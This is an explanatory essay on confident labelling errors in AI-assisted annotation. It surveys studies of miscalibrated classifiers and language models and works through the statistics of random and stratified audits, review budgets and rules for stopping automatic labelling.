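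The undetected errors also affect later steps. If the team recalibrates its scores on the reviewed comments alone, it has no data above the cutoff, so the fitted curve is a guess there. A model trained on the finished dataset then learns the 150 wrong labels as correct answers.

Meanwhile, the measured accuracy goes up. Suppose training on people's corrections halves the uncertain errors in the next 10,000 comments, from 850 to 425, but leaves the 150 confident errors unchanged. Reviewers now find 425 errors, so the error rate appears to have fallen from 8.5% to 4.3%, but the true rate has fallen from 10% to 5.8%. The share of errors that reviewers never see has risen from 15% to 26%. If the team reviews fewer comments because of the apparent improvement, even more errors will go unreviewed.

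The standard dataset for sorting documents into 16 types is an extreme case. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reviewed all 400,000 of its scanned pages and found about 10.5% of the labels wrong. The best published model matches 98.8% of the test labels. If the test labels are wrong at the same rate as the rest, that model must be reproducing nearly nine out of ten wrong labels. Some of this is probably copying, since about 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. A classifier can learn a labelling model's consistent errors in the same way, although the errors in this dataset don't come from such a model.

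### Early research on unknown unknowns

In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost studied a classifier that kept advertisements off web pages with hate speech. They called confident errors "unknown unknowns" and argued that uncertainty sampling is the wrong way to find them because it picks the cases on which the classifier has low confidence. Random checks can find these errors, but people have to check too many pages when the label is rare. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier misses 5% of those pages, people have to inspect about 20,000 pages to find one miss.

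Attenberg and colleagues instead paid workers on a crowdsourcing site to find web pages that the classifier would get wrong. The payment for each success rose with the classifier's confidence, up to 50 cents. An early version failed because workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were easier to find. The researchers then set a separate task for each kind of error.

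In the final version, the hate speech classifier was wrong on 27% of the pages workers submitted, compared with 9% of a random sample spread evenly over the confidence scale. For an adult content classifier, the figures were over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had called the page harmless with 100% confidence. The errors seemed to form coherent groups, so correcting one might help with others. But because workers chose the pages, the 27% doesn't measure how often the classifier was wrong across the web.

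Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the search for confident errors. Their example is a classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats. It learns to classify by colour, so it confidently labels a white dog as a cat. It makes the same error on every white dog in the collection, so finding one of these errors helps locate the others.

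The method first groups the confidently labelled examples by their features and confidence scores. People check one example from each group. After that, an algorithm repeatedly chooses the group with the highest value of

$$\bar{u}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{u}_i$ is the share of errors among the examples checked in group $i$, $n_i$ is the number checked there and $t$ is the number checked in all groups. The square root is a bonus for groups about which little is known. Suppose people have found two errors in ten checks of one group and none in two checks of another. The values are 0.90 and 1.58, so the next check goes to the second group, even though it has produced no errors yet. The full method also subtracts the cost of each check and gives less weight to old results as a group runs out of unchecked examples.

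On the cat and dog photos, this search did better than random selection, choosing the least certain examples, and two methods for finding outliers. It depends on errors occurring in clusters that the available features can describe. Lakkaraju and colleagues created such clusters in three of their four datasets by removing whole subgroups from the training data, so a team should expect smaller gains on errors that arise naturally.

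### Measurements in language models

Language models make confident errors even on questions they can answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, collected trivia questions that an open-weight model answered correctly every time in a plain format. They asked each question again in a new setting, such as a message from a child with a school project, and kept the wrong answers. For each of three measures of certainty, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers had a certainty above that threshold.

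Post-training made the problem of confident errors worse. About 20% of the pretrained Mistral 7B's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5. After instruction tuning, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma 2 27B was no better than the 9B version. Using agreement among repeated samples instead of token probabilities left more of these errors undetected.

Rewording the question exposed many of the errors but not all. When Simhi and colleagues compared two settings, 18% to 36% of the high-probability errors found in either occurred in both, compared with 3% to 13% expected by chance. These figures don't estimate how often a labelling model goes wrong, because the settings were chosen to cause errors and the study left out questions the models couldn't answer. *HACK* (2025) treats errors on such questions separately. A model that lacks the right answer fails on direct questions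 too, and rewording the prompt will probably produce the same error.

*Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) asked GPT-4.1 mini 532 yes-or-no factual questions and had it state its confidence in each answer. The model got 36.1% of the questions wrong. On 21.1% of all the questions, it was wrong with a stated confidence of at least 0.8. A team that reviewed only the answers below 0.8 would therefore have missed 58% of the errors.

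Small disturbances may not reveal confident errors. Okutomi added random noise to the questions' internal representations in three open-weight models and measured how far each model's state moved. It moved about as far for 40 questions that GPT-4.1 mini had confidently answered wrong as for 40 it had confidently answered right. This is weak evidence, since the models that received the noise were not the one that made the errors, but it is consistent with the errors that persisted after rewording in the other study.

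Letting the model abstain was more effective. With a prompt to criticise its answer and the option to abstain, GPT-4.1 mini answered 57% of the questions, and confident errors fell to 6.4% of the total. Results got worse in some subject areas, including literature and technical standards. Scores that needed no human labels, such as entropy, did not predict which areas would benefit, but the error rate on labelled questions did. A team that adds an "unsure" option should therefore test it on labelled examples from each topic.

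### Where confident errors come from

A labelling model can apply its own idea of a category instead of the team's. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested this by swapping definitions between labels. The label "rally", for example, might come with the definition of a different kind of protest. A model that follows the guideline should then change its answers. Mistral 7B mostly didn't:

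| Texts | Followed the swapped definition | Kept the original label |
|---|---|---|
| Protest reports, 8 labels | 10.8% | 55.8% |
| Political violence, 12 labels | 12.9% | 20.9% |
| Party manifestos, 49 labels | 3.2% | 30.3% |

Most of the remaining answers matched neither. Fine-tuning on human labels raised accuracy on the ordinary task but made the model keep the original label even more often, by 5 to 29 percentage points. The swap is an extreme test of small models, and the study didn't measure confidence. Still, the result shows why a team that uses a common word in an unusual sense, such as counting insults to politicians as "hateful", can't assume that good accuracy elsewhere means the model is using the team's definition.

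*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) used a milder test with realistic alternatives. Three models labelled the same texts under two competing definitions of a concept, such as hate speech or terrorism. For all six concepts, changing the definition altered more labels on average than paraphrasing it, so the models did respond to the guideline. A team can run this check without human labels. If its own definition and a clearly different one produce almost the same labels, the model is probably ignoring both.

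Worked examples convey an unusual rule better than definitions alone. When Mishra and colleagues changed the labels on the examples to match the swapped definitions, the model followed the new mapping much more often. But examples also spread errors. On the two tasks where adding similar labelled texts to the prompt helped most, copying the most common label among those texts gave 74% to 93% of the improvement. If a team draws its examples from unreviewed labels, the model may repeat one confident error on every similar comment.

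Sometimes annotators follow a rule that isn't in the guideline. Confidence was almost useless on the empathy task in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*. All 19 language models had a macro-F1 between 21 and 31 on that task, below the 33 of random guessing, while an older classifier trained on the human labels had reached 72. The labels therefore follow a pattern that a model can learn from examples, but apparently not from the task description.

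Surface cues can mislead a model as badly as definitions can. Most of the pages that Larson and Leach studied came from lawsuits against tobacco companies and are stamped with identification codes. A classifier that used only features of these codes got 69% of the document types right, and a leading model lost 11 points of accuracy when Larson and Leach removed the codes. In a comment dataset, a group's name or a laughing emoji could mislead a model in the same way. The model would give the label "hateful" a high probability for a friendly comment that mentions the group, because the cue is unmistakable.

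False knowledge matters when the label depends on a fact, such as whether a phrase comes from a banned song. Changes in the collection can cause errors of every kind. Image models trained on the tobacco documents lost 14 to 28 points of accuracy on documents from other sources, while models that read the text lost only 3 to 4. They also became worse at recognising documents outside the 16 types.

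### What a random audit can rule out

An audit sample is the only remedy that doesn't require a theory about what causes the errors. The team draws comments at random from the unreviewed part, and people judge them as they would any others. In the opening example, an audit of 200 of the 7,000 comments would contain about four of the 150 errors on average. Finding four would give an estimated error rate of 2%, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 5.0%, or about 40 to 350 wrong labels.

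A team can easily read too much into a small audit, as a recent study shows. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) built reference data from 23 clinical trial protocols, the documents that set out a trial's design. For each item, such as the main endpoint or the dosage, GPT-5 compared one human and two machine extractions, gave a final answer and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Two experts divided the 40 items with the lowest confidence between them and confirmed GPT-5's answer on 35. Both experts then reviewed 24 random items from the rest and confirmed all of them.

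Babaeipour and colleagues conclude that their reference data are about as accurate as fully manual work by two independent annotators. That may be so, but 24 items can't show it. When an audit of $n$ examples finds no errors, the highest error rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which for 24 items is 11.7%. The comparison between the two groups is weak as well. If GPT-5's confidence had nothing to do with its accuracy, all five rejected answers would still have fallen among the 40 low-confidence items about 9% of the time. And if the experts saw GPT-5's answer before forming their own, anchoring may have hidden some errors.

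| Audit with no errors found | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Even a large enough audit for the average can miss a concentrated fault. If $g$ of $N$ unreviewed comments form a group whose labels are all wrong, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none of them is approximately

$$\left(1 - \frac{g}{N}\right)^n$$

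For a group of 100 among the 7,000 comments, an audit of 200 has roughly a 6% chance of missing it entirely:

| Comments in the group | Audit of 100 | Audit of 200 | Audit of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 49% | 24% | 6% |
| 20 | 75% | 56% | 32% |

Seeing one error from the group may not be enough, since a single error looks like an accident. An audit of 200 checks has a 22% chance of containing at most one of the 100.

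Human mistakes matter more in an audit than in the review queue because real errors are scarcer there. If judges mislabel 2% of easy comments, an audit of 200 will produce about four false alarms alongside the four real errors. A second judge should look at every disagreement, which adds only about eight judgements. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) lists three possible explanations for a disagreement: the model failed to apply a clear rule, the guideline doesn't cover the case, or the human label is doubtful. Only the first is plainly the model's error, though a gap in the guideline can affect hundreds of other comments.

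The judges should not know which comments belong to the audit, so the team should shuffle them in with the uncertain ones. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 120 people corrected the boxes a model had drawn around objects in street photos. Half of them saw coloured borders that showed how uncertain the model was about each box's position. These people worked slightly faster and produced slightly more accurate boxes overall, but they were less likely to change a box marked as certain. The benefits outweigh that drawback in ordinary review, but in an audit it would steer people away from the errors they are supposed to find, which is another reason to hide the scores.

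The same study illustrates that a score applies only to the question it came from. A model can be confident that an object is a cyclist and still put the box in the wrong place. If each comment gets one label for hatefulness and another for the group it targets, the second label needs its own score and audit.

### Auditing by topic and label

Errors are rarely spread evenly. In the tobacco documents, the share of wrong labels ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. On the TikTok comments, Hakimi and colleagues found that most of their labelling set-ups flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition. A stratified audit takes a set number of comments from each topic and each predicted label, so it checks even the small groups.

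This helps if the errors are in a small topic and hurts if they are in a large one. Suppose the 7,000 unreviewed comments cover ten topics, and one topic contains the group of 100 wrong labels. The table shows the chance that an audit of 200 comments misses the whole group.

| Size of the topic | 200 at random | 20 from each topic | 100 at random and 10 from each topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 comments | 6% | 1% | 3% |
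| 3,000 comments | 6% | 51% | 17% |

Taking 20 comments from each topic gives the large topic far fewer checks than the roughly 86 it would get in a random sample. The mixed design is a reasonable compromise when the team doesn't know where the errors are. Dividing comments by topic won't help with errors that occur across topics, such as those caused by sarcasm, and the team may do better to group comments by style or length.

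Rare predicted labels also need extra checks because a random audit, like a random pilot, contains few comments with those labels. Checking more of the comments labelled hateful will show whether the model is wrongly flagging people. Finding hateful comments labelled harmless takes many more checks because they are mixed into a larger group.

To estimate the overall error rate from a stratified audit, the team has to weight each group's error rate by the group's size. This is the same inverse-probability weighting used for estimating a quantity. Suppose people find 4 errors in 20 checks of a topic with 500 comments, and 1 error in 180 checks of the other 6,500 comments. The weighted error rate is 1.9%, while pooling the checks would give 2.5%.

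### Searching where errors are likely

Random audits measure confident errors well but correct very few of them. To correct more, the team needs a signal other than the labelling model's score. The easiest one to get is the labels from a second model, made by another developer. Suppose the second model gives the same wrong label on half of the 150 confident errors and is wrong on 5% of the 6,850 comments that the labelling model got right. The two models then disagree on about 418 comments, and 75 of these disagreements are errors by the labelling model. People who review all the disagreements will find a labelling model error in 18% of their checks, compared with 2% in a random audit.

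The other 75 errors stay hidden, and because models' errors are correlated, the number of hidden errors may be much larger. Whether a second model helps depends on the task. On 266 examples of Indian English dialect, the commercial classifier Jev was right and the best language model wrong 106 times, and the reverse happened 40 times, so either could have exposed many of the other's errors. On the empathy task, every model the team might have added did badly. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) compared small models with larger ones from the same family on multilingual exam questions. Both models missed 64% to 67% of the questions, and the small models had high error rates even where they were most confident.

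A team can also train a small model to predict which labels are wrong, as *ACT as Human* does to choose examples for review. But all 850 known errors in the opening example come from the 3,000 low-scoring comments, so a predictor trained on them will mostly find more errors where the language model was uncertain. The errors from the audit are more informative, but four are too few to train a predictor. A team can still search from each one by having people check the 20 most similar comments and continuing wherever they find more errors.

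Training a classifier directly on human labels may work better when the labelling model applies the category wrongly. A classifier trained this way on the empathy task far outperformed the language models, and comparing its labels with theirs would have revealed the problem immediately. The training examples need to include a random sample of those the labelling model labelled confidently, because otherwise the classifier is trained only on comments the model was unsure about.

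People can also deliberately look for counterexamples. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* makes this easier by learning simple rules that imitate the model's confident predictions, then asking people to find exceptions. If one rule is that comments with a laughing emoji are harmless, a person can quickly think of an insult with a laughing emoji, and the team can search the collection for real comments like it. This can uncover faults too rare to show up in an audit of practical size. But it is limited to faults that somebody thinks of, and an unsuccessful search is no evidence that the labels are right.

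### Dividing 1,000 judgements

If people can make only 1,000 judgements, each one used for an audit is unavailable for review, where it would probably have corrected more errors. The next table shows this tradeoff for the 10,000 comments with 1,000 errors. It assumes that the scores follow bell curves, with 850 of the errors among the 3,000 lowest scores, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.89.

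| Lowest-scored comments reviewed | Random audit of the rest | Errors corrected | 95% interval for the error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | about 540 | unknown |
| 800 | 200 | about 490 | 2.8%–9.6% |
| 500 | 500 | about 385 | 4.8%–9.4% |

Moving the first 200 judgements to an audit leaves about 50 more errors in the dataset, which lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, but the team learns roughly how many errors remain and has a good chance of noticing a large systematic fault. Moving another 300 leaves about 105 more errors and narrows the interval around the estimate of remaining errors by less than a third.

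A sensible division is 700 judgements for the lowest-scored comments, 200 for the audit and 100 in reserve. If the audit finds two errors with the same cause, the reserve goes to similar comments. Otherwise it goes to the next 100 comments in the ranking, where about 38 labels will be wrong, so the team loses almost nothing by holding it back. The audit should come early, while there is still money to act on the results. A team that has already labelled a random pilot can count the pilot comments above its cutoff towards the 200, as long as it didn't use them to choose the prompt or the cutoff.

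A new task, a new labelling model or an unusual definition needs a larger audit, perhaps 400 of the 1,000. After several clean audits of the same task, 100 may be enough to check for changes. The audit should never shrink to zero, because the team would then have no way of knowing that the data had changed.

### Results that should stop automatic labelling

The team should write down its limits before the audit. For a limit of 5% wrong labels among the unreviewed comments and an audit of 200, the exact binomial bounds at 95% confidence give these rules:

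| Errors found | Decision |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Keep the model's labels |
| 5 to 15 | Undecided: have people review more of the ranking, or run a larger audit |
| 16 or more | Stop, because the error rate is almost certainly above 5% |

The middle range is wide. If the true error rate is 2.1%, an audit of 200 comments will be inconclusive 43% of the time, and an audit of 400 about 10% of the time. With only 700 to 800 comments reviewed, as in the budget above, the true rate is about 6%. That is above a 5% limit, so the audit shouldn't pass and rarely will. The team then has to pay for more review or publish the higher error rate.

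Some findings justify suspending automatic labelling even when the audit finds few errors. Two errors with the same cause are enough to suspend it for that kind of comment until people have checked 20 or 30 more like it. One error may be enough if it is serious, such as a missed threat of violence. If labels at the top of the ranking are wrong as often as those just above the cutoff, the score no longer separates correct labels from wrong ones for that task, and raising the cutoff won't help. The team should also run a new audit before accepting more labels whenever the provider updates the model, or when the share of comments with a given label or a high score jumps from one month to the next.

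Stopping means that people judge the affected comments while the team looks for the cause. A better guideline and a few worked examples may be enough to fix a missing rule or a misread definition. If the model lacks knowledge that the judges have, such as the meaning of local slang, the team may have to send every comment of that kind to people permanently. After any change, the model relabels the whole collection and the team draws a new audit sample.
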